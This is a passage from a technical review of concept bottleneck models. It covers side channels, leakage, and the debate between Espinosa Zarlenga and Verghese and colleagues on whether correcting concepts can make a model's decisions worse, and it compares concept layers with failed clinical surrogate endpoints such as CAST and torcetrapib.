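Here μ_r and μ_c are the averages for the unnamed units and the concepts before the correction, and z_c* contains the corrected concept logits. Σ_cc contains the covariances among the concepts, and Σ_rc contains those between the unnamed units and the concepts. If one concept and one unnamed unit each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5, raising the concept's logit by 2 raises the unnamed logit by 1 on average. If the covariance is zero, the unnamed logit does not change.

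With 22 concepts and 20 unnamed units, the new model identified 68.2% of the birds in CUB, compared with 49.0% for a similar model without the unnamed units and 64.8% for an ordinary network. When all 22 concepts were corrected, the new model exceeded 90%, above the 84.9% ceiling for these concepts, so the unnamed units still contributed to the corrected decisions. These figures do not show how much the update helped, and Marcou and colleagues note that the update does little if the model learns only weak covariances between concepts and unnamed units.

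### How much the side channel matters

Debot and Marra measure a model's reliance on its side channel, z, by replacing z with values that do not depend on the image and counting how often the decision stays the same. They call this fraction the sidechannel independence score, and 100% means that the side channel never changed a decision. For a score of 60% on 1,000 images, they give a margin of error of plus or minus two points, but the inequality they use gives about four.

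Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even when the task was to add two handwritten digits, where the concepts determine the label and some of the label predictors were flexible enough to compute it. Models evidently use a side channel even when they don't need one. A label predictor that is too simple for the task also encourages side-channel use, just as it encourages leakage into concept scores.

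Debot and Marra then added a training penalty for differences between the model's decisions with and without the side channel. On CelebA, the most accurate linear model lost only 0.2 points of accuracy, and its largest weights shifted from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair. They also point out that a model can respond well to corrections and still rely heavily on the side channel.

Kalampalikis and colleagues instead measure the concepts' share of predictive power, φ_c / (φ_c + φ_z), where φ_c and φ_z are the Shapley values of the concepts and the side channel. On the clothing task with complete concepts, models with a higher share gained more accuracy from corrections. With incomplete concepts, the side channel's outputs varied a lot for T-shirts and shirts, which the concepts can't separate, and hardly at all for trousers and dresses. This suggests that the side channel mostly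 supplied information that the concepts lacked.

Language models can have a concept layer too. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs with a concept module just before the layer that scores possible output words. According to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, the model splits its internal representation into about 33,000 named concepts, about 100,000 concepts it discovered during training, and a residual. Each word's score, or logit, is the sum of these parts' contributions, so the developers can divide it exactly among them.

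Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports that more than 84% of the contribution came from the concept module on text held out from training. That figure apparently includes the discovered concepts, so the named concepts' share could be much lower. Madsen and colleagues found that the share passing through concepts rose as they trained models with more computing power.

A large share of the logit does not guarantee that the concepts determined the choice of word. Suppose a model is choosing between two words:

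| | From concepts | From residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 8.4 | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| Second word | 8.5 | 1.0 | 9.5 |

The concepts supply 84% of the first word's logit, but that word scores highest only because of the residual. Switching off the residual and counting how many words change, as Debot and Marra do for images, would be more informative.

### The case for harmless leakage

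Most researchers in the field treat leakage as a fault to remove. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some of it is necessary, and counts declared side channels as a form of leakage. The argument has four steps:

1. Real concept sets are usually incomplete.
2. A model that uses only an incomplete set of concepts loses accuracy.
3. Leakage need not spoil interventions if it is sufficient and localised.
4. Leakage of this kind is therefore benign, and developers should encourage it.

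As the section on completeness described, there is good evidence that concept sets are incomplete outside the standard benchmarks. There is also good evidence for the loss of accuracy. *Concept frustration* (2026) also predicts that a concept bottleneck model will be less accurate than an opaque network when the task depends strongly on unnamed concepts.

But a loss of accuracy justifies leakage only if accuracy matters more than a full explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this a weak assumption and cites user studies in support. The assumption is more contestable than that, since a hospital might reasonably prefer a less accurate model whose reasons its doctors can check.

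The third step depends on two definitions. Suppose each concept's representation has a part C̄ᵢ that an intervention overwrites and a residual part Rᵢ that it leaves alone, and let R stand for all the residual parts together. Leakage is sufficient if

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

This means that the residual parts supply nearly all the information about the label that an incomplete concept set leaves out. Leakage is localised if, for every concept i,

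I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ),

where Ĉ₋ᵢ is the representations of the other concepts and C₋ᵢ is their true values. In other words, the part that a user can overwrite should add about as much information about the label as the true concept value does. If the residual part repeated this information, the label predictor could ignore the correction.

To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss: the label loss after every concept has its true value. This is the endpoint loss. If the label predictor is flexible enough, the lowest average loss it can reach on corrected inputs is

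H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

Training can't change H(Y | C), which depends only on the data. It can reduce the loss further only by increasing I(Y; R | C), which must be high for sufficiency. The proof assumes that interventions overwrite only the concept part.

Localisation is harder to train for directly. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that it emerges anyway, because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using a concept where the intervention supplies it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. The main evidence is that networks trained with the endpoint loss respond to corrections, including the network described earlier that had no concept-alignment loss.

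With 22 concepts on CUB, large hybrid models responded strongly to corrections when trained with the endpoint loss, but hardly responded when trained without it. Marcou and colleagues found the same for their design when they increased the unnamed units from 20 to 500. However, the loss can't preserve information that an intervention erases. On AwA2 with nine concepts, plain models trained with the endpoint loss still became less accurate at first as Espinosa Zarlenga corrected their concepts.

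### Matching weights

Espinosa Zarlenga's main comparison is between a hybrid model and an independently trained one. Both score the same 22 concepts, but the hybrid model also has a side channel of 500 unnamed units and is trained with the endpoint loss. The hybrid model identified 73.3% of the birds and the independent model 47.6%. Their average AUCs for recognising concepts were almost equal, at 93.7% and 93.9%.

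Both label predictors are linear, so it is possible to compare their weights. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model and counted how many appeared on both lists:

| Compared with an independent model | Average overlap in the top five |
|---|---|
| Another independent model, different random seed | 4.45 |
| Hybrid model with endpoint loss | 4.31 |
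| Hybrid model without endpoint loss | 2.01 |

The overlap of 4.31 is striking because the hybrid model had 522 inputs available. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why we should call the independent model interpretable but not the hybrid one.

The overlap shows that the endpoint loss makes the label predictor give the concepts similar relative importance. This is partly because the loss trains the label predictor on true concept values, as independent training does. But the overlap doesn't show that the decisions depend mainly on the concepts, for two reasons.

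A list of the top five weights doesn't show how much the other inputs contribute together. Five concept scores with weights of 2 can change a species' total by at most 10, but 500 unnamed units with weights of 0.1 change it by 50 if they all rise by 1.

The other is that the size of a weight depends on the scale of its input. Concept scores lie between 0 and 1, but the unnamed units have no such limit. Suppose a model for the three-feature example has an unnamed unit equal to 10u and decides 1 when

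a + b + 0.1 × (10u) > 1.5.

Its two largest weights belong to a and b, exactly as in a model without u. But it still computes the majority rule, so u determines the outcome whenever a and b differ.

The hybrid model's results confirm that it uses the unnamed units, because after several corrections it was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 concepts corrected. To measure how often the unnamed units change a decision, one could keep an image's concept scores and replace the values of its unnamed units with those from another image.

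### Corrections that make a decision worse

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, replied in October 2026. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the authors. The paper defines intervention harm as the rise in average loss after someone replaces a set S of concept scores with their true values:

η(S) = R(S) − R(∅),

where R(S) is the model's average loss after the corrections and R(∅) is its loss before any. Medicine has a counterpart in the surrogate paradox, where a treatment improves a surrogate that goes with better outcomes and yet makes the outcome worse.

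Verghese and colleagues prove that sufficiency and localisation do not rule out such harm. For any allowed shortfall in sufficiency, however small, and any level of harm, however large, there is a model that satisfies localisation exactly, stays within that shortfall and exceeds that level of harm.

Their proof constructs an example, shown here with numbers. A named concept C and an unnamed feature U are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the label is C + 10U. The encoder's prediction of C, written Ĉ, is wrong 1% of the time. The model also has an unnamed unit Z, which is 0 when Ĉ and U are equal and 1 when they differ. The label predictor computes U from Ĉ and Z, then outputs Ĉ + 10U.

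Suppose C and U are both 1, so the label is 11, but the encoder predicts Ĉ = 0:

| | Concept | Z | Inferred U | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| After correction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The correction fixes the concept but leaves Z unchanged, so the label predictor infers the wrong value of U. The average squared error over all cases rises from 0.01 to 1, and replacing the 10 with a larger number can make this increase as large as we like. Z supplies all but 0.08 bits of the one bit that C leaves out, so the leakage is nearly sufficient. A more accurate encoder would reduce the gap.

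Localisation holds because both sides of its formula equal one bit. The true concept value provides one bit of information about the label. Once Z is known, Ĉ also provides one bit, but the label predictor needs that bit to recover U. The definition compares only the amounts of information, not what the information is about.

The theorem shows that the two conditions don't guarantee safe corrections when sufficiency is only approximate, but it doesn't show that models trained with the endpoint loss will behave as badly as the one in the example. The endpoint loss would favour a better solution, in which Z equals U and corrections can't scramble it. The harm in the example also depends on how errors are scored. The model is wrong 1% of the time both before and after the correction, and only the size of the errors grows, so the correction would do no harm on average if the label were a category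 and every mistake counted equally.

### Harm on the way to full correction

Verghese and colleagues tested trained models separately. The endpoint loss concerns the state in which every concept is correct, but a user who checks a few concepts out of fifty never reaches that state. They therefore added a second loss, which penalises any correction that makes the label loss worse than it was one step earlier:

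L_mono = E[ max(0, ℓ(S ∪ {i}) − ℓ(S)) ].

Here ℓ(S) is the label loss for one image after correcting the concepts in S, and i is the next concept to correct. There are too many possible steps to check, so training samples a few at random for each batch of images. The penalty can't change the concept scores directly, so the encoder can't distort them to avoid it.

For the main experiment, they drew 80 sets of 50 concepts from the 312 attributes in CUB. They trained three hybrid models on each set, one with neither extra loss, one with the endpoint loss and one with both. Each model had 32 unnamed units. They then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders and recorded the average loss at every step.

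Without either extra loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With the endpoint loss, full correction lowered it by 0.0019, but on 91.2% of the correction paths, the loss rose above its uncorrected value at some intermediate step. Adding the second loss cut this share to 51.4%. Accuracy without corrections was about 78% in all three cases.

These percentages make the problem look larger than it is, because Verghese and colleagues counted any rise above one hundred-millionth as harm. With the endpoint loss alone, the largest rise they found for each model averaged 0.0054. A rise of that size lowers the probability the model gives the correct species by about half a percent of its value, for example from 60% to 59.7%. With both losses, the average was 0.0004. However, each rise is itself an average over all the test images, so a small one can hide much worse predictions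 on some images and better predictions on others.

Correcting concepts in random order may also have caused some of the harm, because one belly colour can be corrected long before another that is incompatible with it. Verghese and colleagues acknowledge that some intermediate states are implausible and suggest that future training focus on plausible ones.

Harm was more common when the concepts left more of the label unexplained. The same was true in an experiment with artificial data that covered all 120 orders of correcting five concepts. In that experiment, models with neither extra loss had harmful steps on 84% of paths. The endpoint loss mainly reduced harm after full correction, while the penalty on harmful steps mainly reduced harm at intermediate steps.

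### Common ground

The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Both treat incomplete concept sets as normal and accept that a strict bottleneck then reduces accuracy. They also agree that leaked information can damage interventions but doesn't have to, and that the endpoint loss helps. Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded that benign leakage alone does not make a model respond well to corrections, because the response also depends on the label predictor. Both papers also recognize the separate problem of leakage poisoning on unusual images.

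Espinosa Zarlenga's original definition of benign leakage requires sufficiency and localisation, while Verghese and colleagues want to judge a model by every partial correction a user might make. Both standards concern whether corrections improve predictions, and neither requires the named concepts to account for the decisions the model makes when nobody intervenes.

### Giving u its own unit

In the original three-feature model, correcting the score for a overwrote the information about u. Now suppose the scores for a and b are exact and u has its own unnamed unit. The label predictor outputs the majority value of the three. Correcting a or b changes nothing because both scores already have their true values, so accuracy stays at 100%.

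When the encoder makes mistakes, correcting all of them always gives the right decision, but correcting only some can do harm. Suppose a is 1 and b and u are 0, so the label is 0, but the encoder has both a and b wrong. The two mistakes cancel out, and the decision is correct. Correcting only a then gives two ones and a zero, which makes the decision wrong. This happens without any leakage, so harm from a partial correction is not always a sign of leakage.

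This model also shows that leakage can be harmless without being localised. Here, a provides 0.5 bits of information about the label when b and u are known, but only 0.31 bits when b alone is known. The two sides of the localisation formula therefore differ by 0.19 bits, although the unnamed unit holds only u and full correction never does harm. Espinosa Zarlenga describes benign leakage as necessary for a model to be accurate and respond well to corrections, but this model is accurate and responds well without meeting the definition.

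The explanation is still incomplete with a separate unit for u, because when a and b differ, the decision depends on u, whose unit has no name. The table compares this model with the original and with one that ignores u. The last column gives the uncertainty that remains about the decision once a and b are known.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy after correction | Sidechannel independence score | H(ŷ given c) |
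|---|---|---|---|---|
| u hidden in the score for a | 100% | 75% | 100% | 0.5 bits |
| u in a separate unnamed unit | 100% | 100% | 75% | 0.5 bits |
| Decides 1 only if a and b are both present | 75% | 75% | 100% | 0 bits |

The original model has a perfect sidechannel independence score only because it has no declared side channel to switch off. Debot and Marra's metric assumes that the concept scores don't leak, so a developer could improve a model's result by moving information from the side channel into the concept scores, where users would be less likely to notice it.

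Espinosa Zarlenga argues that with incomplete concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions, so the leaky model loses little. The model in the last row is a counterexample. It is wrong a quarter of the time, but a and b fully explain all its decisions, including the wrong ones. Moving u to a separate unit raises accuracy by 25 points, but a and b no longer fully explain the decisions. Users can still see that something besides the named concepts may have affected a decision, which they can't see in the model that hides u in the score for a.

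## Clinical surrogate failures and what they predict for concept layers

Correcting a model's concepts can make its decisions worse, just as a drug can improve a surrogate endpoint but harm patients. Doctors discovered the harm from several such drugs only because they ran trials long enough to count deaths. The ways those surrogates failed suggest faults to look for in a concept layer.

### Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack

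After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing the extra beats with drugs saved lives. The patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*). Before randomising patients, the researchers checked that a study drug could suppress their extra beats, so the surrogate responded to treatment in everyone they compared.

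The final analysis covered 1,498 patients over an average of ten months. Of the 755 who received encainide or flecainide, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). Arrhythmia caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo. The drugs therefore multiplied total mortality by about 2.4 and deaths from arrhythmia by about 2.6.

Karakasis and colleagues give higher ratios, 2.5 and 3.6. These fit the interim counts from 1989, when the trial stopped using both drugs because of the excess deaths. DeMets, in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*, lists those counts as 56 deaths against 22, including 33 sudden deaths against 9.

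The trial did not establish why the drugs killed people. A likely reason is that flecainide slows the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. In tissue short of blood, a slowed signal can circle back and set off a dangerous rhythm. The drug could therefore suppress the extra beats doctors were counting and still cause a lethal arrhythmia.

If this explanation is right, the harm depends on the patient. Karakasis and colleagues argue that doctors have applied the CAST result too widely, to patients with much healthier hearts. They cite a study of patients with atrial fibrillation and stable coronary disease, in which 9.1% of those on flecainide died within three years, compared with 19.3% of similar patients on another class of drugs. The study was not randomised, so doctors may have given flecainide to healthier patients. Even so, a surrogate that misleads in one group of patients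 may be harmless in another.

### Cholesterol, blood pressure, bone density and blood sugar

The drug torcetrapib raises HDL cholesterol, and people with more HDL tend to have less heart disease. In a trial of 15,067 patients at high cardiovascular risk, everyone took a statin and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, torcetrapib had raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL, the harmful kind of cholesterol, by 25%. But patients taking torcetrapib had a 25% higher rate of major cardiovascular events and a 58% higher rate of death.

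The drug also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 millimetres of mercury, a warning that anyone who looked only at cholesterol would have missed. Adler and colleagues estimated that lowering systolic pressure by 5 millimetres reduces major cardiovascular events by about 10%, so a rise of 5.4 might increase them by about 12%. That is half of the observed increase, but the confidence interval for the observed increase runs from 9% to 44%, so blood pressure might explain nearly all of it.

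Blood pressure can be a misleading surrogate. In septic shock, a severe infection makes blood pressure collapse, partly because the body produces too much nitric oxide, which relaxes the blood vessels. The drug 546C88 blocks nitric oxide production. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* (Verghis, Blackwood and colleagues, 2023) notes that the drug helped more patients recover from shock within 72 hours but increased mortality.

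In a larger trial of 797 patients, *Multiple-center, randomized, placebo-controlled, double-blind study* (2004), 59% of the patients on the drug died within 28 days, compared with 49% on placebo. Doctors had adjusted the dose to keep each patient's mean arterial pressure between 70 and 90. Earlier testing had shown that the drug narrowed the blood vessels but also reduced how much blood the heart pumped and how much oxygen that blood delivered. Blood pressure is an excellent surrogate in trials of hypertension drugs, but here doctors could reach the target pressure while the patient's circulation got worse.

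Fluoride treatment for osteoporosis had a similar problem. In a trial of 202 postmenopausal women that DeMets describes, fluoride increased bone density by 35% in the spine and 12% at the hip. But it didn't reduce spinal fractures, and the women taking it had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 in the control group. Bone density measures how much mineral a bone contains, not how well it resists breaking.

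The diabetes drug rosiglitazone is a disputed case. The FDA approved it in 1999 based on small, short studies designed mainly to show that it lowered blood glucose (Nissen, 2013, *Rosiglitazone*). In 2007, Nissen and a colleague pooled 42 trials and found that the drug increased the odds of a heart attack by 43%, with a confidence interval from 3% to 98%.

A later trial, RECORD, compared rosiglitazone with standard diabetes drugs in 4,447 patients over an average of 5.5 years. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* reports almost identical rates of cardiovascular hospitalisation or death in the two groups. The rate of heart attacks was 14% higher on rosiglitazone, but the confidence interval ran from 20% lower to 63% higher, so the trial neither confirmed nor excluded the risk. Rosiglitazone left the European market in 2010. The American College of Cardiology's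 *FDA Relaxes Prescription Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2014) reports that the FDA restricted the drug's use but later lifted the restrictions, citing the RECORD results. The evidence that rosiglitazone causes heart failure is stronger. *Thiazolidinediones* cites a pooled analysis of four trials in which the drug doubled the risk.

A surrogate can also make a good treatment look bad. In a trial of 1,441 people with diabetes, doctors tested whether tight control of blood glucose protects eyesight. Patients under tight control tended to have more microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the retina) at first, but they had less visual impairment over the longer term. If the researchers had relied on the early microaneurysms, they might have abandoned the treatment.

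### How common the problem is

We can't estimate how often surrogates mislead from well-known failures, because people remember them for having failed. Comparisons across many trials are more informative. Ciani, Manyara and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate endpoints in trials*, cite an analysis in which trials with a surrogate as their main outcome reported larger benefits than trials with an outcome that matters directly to patients. The ratio of odds ratios was 1.46, with an interval from 1.05 to 2.04. At that ratio, if a treatment multiplied the odds of a good result by 1.2 in trials with patient outcomes, we would expect it to multiply them by about 1.75 in trials with surrogates.

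Ciani and colleagues describe this as overestimating the benefit. But a surrogate may respond more strongly than the outcome, which is a mistake only if someone treats the two effects as equal. The ratio also compares different trials. To make such comparisons fairer, *Treatment effect bias in randomised controlled trials using surrogate outcomes* matched trials by patient population, intervention, journal and year. Following the same drug from approval onwards would be more direct, but suitable trials are rare. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* found larger effects in the original surrogate trials than in later trials with patient outcomes, but it included only three of the later trials.

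Many surrogates have held up well. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* describes blood pressure as a well-established surrogate for cardiovascular disease, and eye pressure as one for glaucoma. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) lists disease-free survival as a good surrogate for overall survival after surgery for colon or stomach cancer, and metastasis-free survival as one for localised prostate cancer. These cancer surrogates may work partly because they are based on events that are serious in themselves and closer to death than a laboratory measurement is.

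### Four ways for a surrogate to fail

In 1996, Thomas Fleming and David DeMets described four ways a surrogate can fail. The table pairs each with a similar fault in a concept layer. These pairings are analogies that no published work appears to have made.

| In medicine | In a concept layer |
|---|---|
| The surrogate is not on the path from the disease to the outcome | The label predictor ignores the concept's score |
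| The treatment works through the surrogate, but the disease also does harm in other ways | Correcting a score changes little, because other scores or unnamed units contain the same information |
| The treatment works in a way that the surrogate does not reflect | An unnamed feature changes the decision without changing any stated concept |
| The treatment has effects unrelated to the disease | A correction, or a change to the image, disturbs the decision in a way unrelated to the concept |

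A surrogate can predict an outcome well without being on the causal path to it. Extra heartbeats may be partly a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them would not repair the damage. Similarly, a concept score that the label predictor ignores can still predict the decision if it correlates with another score that influences the decision.

The second fault makes corrections look weak. Corrections had little effect on large hybrid models when Espinosa Zarlenga trained them without the endpoint loss, presumably because the models' unnamed units already held much of the information the concepts could supply. Similarly, a drug that lowers blood glucose may do little for a patient whose arteries are damaged mainly by high blood pressure.

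Prentice's example of a drug that prevents lung cancer without changing how much people smoke fits the third row. In the three-feature example, where the decision is the majority value of the named concepts a and b and the unnamed feature u, changing u can likewise reverse the decision while a and b stay the same.

Torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure belongs in the fourth row, as does leakage poisoning, in which image noise spoils the decision even after someone has corrected every concept. A correction can also have a side effect. For example, replacing the score for a with 0.9 erases the information that score carried about u.

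One clinical case can fit several rows, and we may not be able to tell from the trial which explanation is right. CAST fits both the first and fourth rows, because suppressing the extra beats may have done no good and the drugs also did harm. With a network, we can separate these explanations by overwriting one score at a time and then changing the image while holding the scores fixed.

### The surrogate paradox

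*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives CAST as an example of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that goes with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele identified three possible sources, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* presents as questions to ask about any proposed surrogate:

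- Could the treatment harm patients directly, without going through the surrogate?
- Could something else influence both the surrogate and the outcome, and so explain why they go together?
- Could the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate changes the outcome?

The first question concerns a direct effect, which in a concept bottleneck model could be a declared side channel. If we take the true concept values as the surrogate, leaked information in the concept scores also counts as a direct effect.

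The second concerns confounding. Suppose half the photographs in a test set are clear and half are blurred, and a model decides the species without using its concepts at all. It gets the wing colour right on 90% of the clear photographs and 50% of the blurred ones, and the same is true of the species. Within each group, whether it gets one right is independent of whether it gets the other right. Across the whole test set, the model gets the species right in 76% of the photographs where it gets the wing colour right, but in only 57% of those where it gets the wing colour wrong. The gap arises because accuracy on both depends on how clear the photograph is, even though the decision doesn't depend on the wing colour.

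The third question concerns a lack of transitivity. Two links can both be positive on average even though the whole chain is negative. Suppose a higher outcome is better and the treatment acts only through the surrogate:

| | Effect of treatment on surrogate | Effect of one unit of surrogate on outcome | Effect of treatment on outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of patients | +3 | −1 | −3 |
| Second half of patients | −1 | +3 | −3 |
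| Average | +1 | +1 | −3 |

The treatment raises the surrogate by 1 on average, and each unit of the surrogate raises the outcome by 1 on average. We might therefore expect the treatment to improve the outcome by 1, but it lowers the outcome by 3 in every single patient. Multiplying the averages leaves out the covariance between the two links:

average effect = (+1) × (+1) + covariance = 1 − 4 = −3.

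The covariance is negative because the treatment raises the surrogate in exactly those patients for whom a higher surrogate is harmful. This happens even though there is no confounding and the surrogate transmits the whole effect of the treatment. Even a strong surrogate therefore does not rule out the paradox, as statisticians showed in 2007.

Stricter conditions do rule it out. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three that are sufficient together:

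1. Among treated patients and among untreated patients, a higher surrogate value goes with a higher chance of exceeding any given outcome.
2. For any given surrogate value, treated patients are at least as likely as untreated patients to exceed it.
3. Treated patients do at least as well as untreated patients with the same surrogate value.

These conditions are enough because we can get from the untreated group's outcomes to the treated group's in two steps, neither of which makes outcomes worse. The first step gives the untreated patients the treated group's mix of surrogate values, which can't make outcomes worse if the first two conditions hold. The second step replaces the untreated patients' outcomes at each surrogate value with those of treated patients, which can't make outcomes worse if the third condition holds. In the example, the second condition fails because half the patients'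 surrogate values fall even though the average rises, so very low values become more common.

Many concept bottleneck models have linear label predictors, which limits how this can happen. In a linear predictor, raising a concept's score by one unit changes a species' total by the same weight in every image, so the effect of the score has zero covariance with anything. If an image edit raises the score on average, the concept's average contribution to that species' total must therefore rise if the weight is positive and fall if it is negative.

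A non-linear predictor lacks this protection. Suppose the decision is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present, and the second concept is present in 40% of images. Turning the first concept on changes the decision from 0 to 1 in 60% of images and from 1 to 0 in the other 40%, an average effect of +0.2. But if the first concept is initially absent from every image and an edit adds it only to those that contain the second, its average score rises by 0.4 while the average decision falls by 0.4.

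### Comparing effects across trials

To find out whether a surrogate can be trusted, researchers can check whether treatments that improved it more also improved the outcome more. This is trial-level validation. For each trial i, they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, αᵢ, and on the outcome, βᵢ, and then fit a line through the results:

βᵢ = m₀ + m₁αᵢ + error.

R², the share of the variation in βᵢ that the line explains, measures how well effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the line doesn't help predict effects on the outcome.

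Comparing treatment effects across trials can give a very different answer from comparing patients. Some women with breast cancer receive drugs before surgery, and a complete response means that the surgeon's samples contain no cancer. Buyse and colleagues report that women with a complete response had a 56% lower rate of relapse and similar events than women without one. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, the treatments' effects on complete response explained only 3% of the variation in their effects on these events, with an interval from 0% to 25%.

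Disease-free survival was a much better surrogate in trials of drugs for HER2-positive breast cancer, in which tumour cells carry large amounts of the HER2 protein. R² was 0.85 (interval 0.67 to 1.00) across eight trials with 21,480 patients, in an analysis that left out one outlying trial. The surrogate also saves a lot of time, because it takes about six years for 20% of these patients to relapse or die and about 13 years for 20% to die.

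Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a surrogate can predict how patients will do but not how well a treatment will work: direct effects, confounding, and doctors reacting to the surrogate. They consider the third arguably the most important. If a woman does not have a complete response, her doctor may prescribe stronger treatment after surgery. A drug that produces fewer complete responses could then lead to the same survival as a better drug, because more of the women who took the weaker drug received stronger treatment later.

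Users of a concept bottleneck model can have the same influence. If radiologists correct the mistakes they notice, a model with poor concept scores may end up nearly as accurate as one with good scores because the radiologists correct the poor model more often. Judging the models themselves by their accuracy with a user's help therefore requires holding the amount of correction fixed.

A validated surrogate can also stop working. In advanced colorectal cancer, researchers use progression-free survival, the time until the disease gets worse or the patient dies, as a surrogate for overall survival. In ten trials from a period when patients had few treatment options after progression, R² was 0.98. In a later analysis of 22 trials, it was 0.46. More effective treatments for patients whose disease had progressed had become available by then, so progression-free survival predicted overall survival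 less well. Buyse and colleagues add that a drug with a new mechanism can also break the relationship. DeMets similarly argues that success with one drug does not guarantee success with the next, even in the same class.

### Many kinds of input change

In an equivalent but untried test for a concept layer, each kind of change to an image would take the place of a clinical trial. The tester might replace backgrounds, change the lighting, blur the picture, cover part of the bird or recolour its wings, and apply each change to many images.

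The test needs a way to predict the change in the decision from the change in the true concepts. Let h(c) be the model's average decision among the original images with concept values c. If an edit changes the concepts from c to c′ and the decision from ŷ to ŷ′, we can compare two averages for each kind of edit:

predicted change = average of h(c′) − h(c)

actual change = average of ŷ′ − ŷ

In the three-feature example, the average decision is 0 when a and b are both absent, 0.5 when one is present and 1 when both are, so h is (a + b)/2. The table shows the results for six kinds of change.

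| Change | Predicted from a and b | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| a from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a and b from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| u from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| a and u from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| a from 0 to 1, u from 1 to 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

A tester who tried only the first three changes would find perfect agreement and an R² of 1. With all six, R² falls to 0.18. As in the older colorectal cancer trials, the relationship holds as long as the interventions all work the same way.

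Testers should therefore hold out some kinds of change while the model and the test are being developed, and should choose those kinds by mechanism. A city background is a weak test if the tester has already used forest and beach backgrounds. Holding out every change of background would be closer to testing a drug with a new mechanism.

R² also depends on which edits the tester includes. Adding twenty more edits that affect only a and b would raise it without any change to the model. The largest gap between predicted and actual change is harder to reduce this way. Surrogate researchers have begun to consider worst cases too. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) examines whether a surrogate stays aligned with the treatment's effect on individuals across a range of possible populations, not just the one studied.

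Averages can hide effects that cancel out, so the tester should also compare the predicted and actual changes image by image. For a real model, the tester would have to estimate h with a classifier and have people label the concepts in the edited images. Labelling would probably be the main expense.

### Reporting what stands in for what

Trial reports have often failed to discuss whether a surrogate was valid. Ciani and colleagues cite a review of 626 trials from 2005 and 2006. Of these, 107 used a surrogate as the main outcome, and only about a third of those discussed its validity. Ciani and colleagues argue that a report should state that the outcome is a surrogate, explain why the researchers chose it and give the evidence for it.

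*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* turns this into a checklist of minimum items for any trial whose main outcome is a surrogate or a combined outcome that includes one. It requires researchers to be explicit about what they did, but not to change their design.

Papers on concept bottleneck models could adopt a similar rule with little extra work. A completeness score computed from true concept values means something different from one computed from the model's concept scores, and the result of a correction depends on the value the experimenter entered. Readers also need to know which kinds of images the researchers tested and whether any information can reach the decision outside the named concepts.

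### Where the comparison breaks down

Clinical outcomes can take years to observe, whereas a network gives its decision at once and anyone with access can rerun it on an edited image. Failing to detect a fault in a concept layer is therefore less excusable than failing to detect one in a clinical surrogate, at least when the fault concerns the model's own decisions. If the question is about the true label, and the label is something like a patient's survival, checking the concept layer can also take years.

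In another respect, concept scores are harder to validate. A blood pressure of 130 means the same thing in every trial, but the meaning of a concept score depends on how the developer trained the model. Parisini and colleagues' two Shapes3D models, for example, were equally accurate, but only one withstood full correction. Evidence that one model's scores are trustworthy may not apply to the next version, even if both use the same list of concepts.

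Concept layers also have many concepts, whereas a trial usually has one surrogate. This can help, just as tracking blood pressure as well as cholesterol would have helped in patients on torcetrapib. But it also makes validation easier to pass by accident. With 112 concepts and only 20 kinds of image change, a linear formula can usually match all 20 changes in the decision exactly, even if the concepts have nothing to do with them. Combining the concepts into a single prediction, as h does, avoids this problem, but then you can't tell from the test which concept was responsible.

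The most important difference between clinical surrogates and concept layers is that people expect a concept layer to explain decisions as well as predict them. Buyse and colleagues point out that a surrogate with a high R² is useful for prediction even if it is not on the causal path from treatment to survival. A regulator can accept such a surrogate, but someone who asks why a model called a bird a crow needs to know which concepts the model used. In the earlier example where black wings and black tails always occur together, the label predictor uses only the wing score, so an explanation that names the tail is wrong however well the tail predicts the decision.
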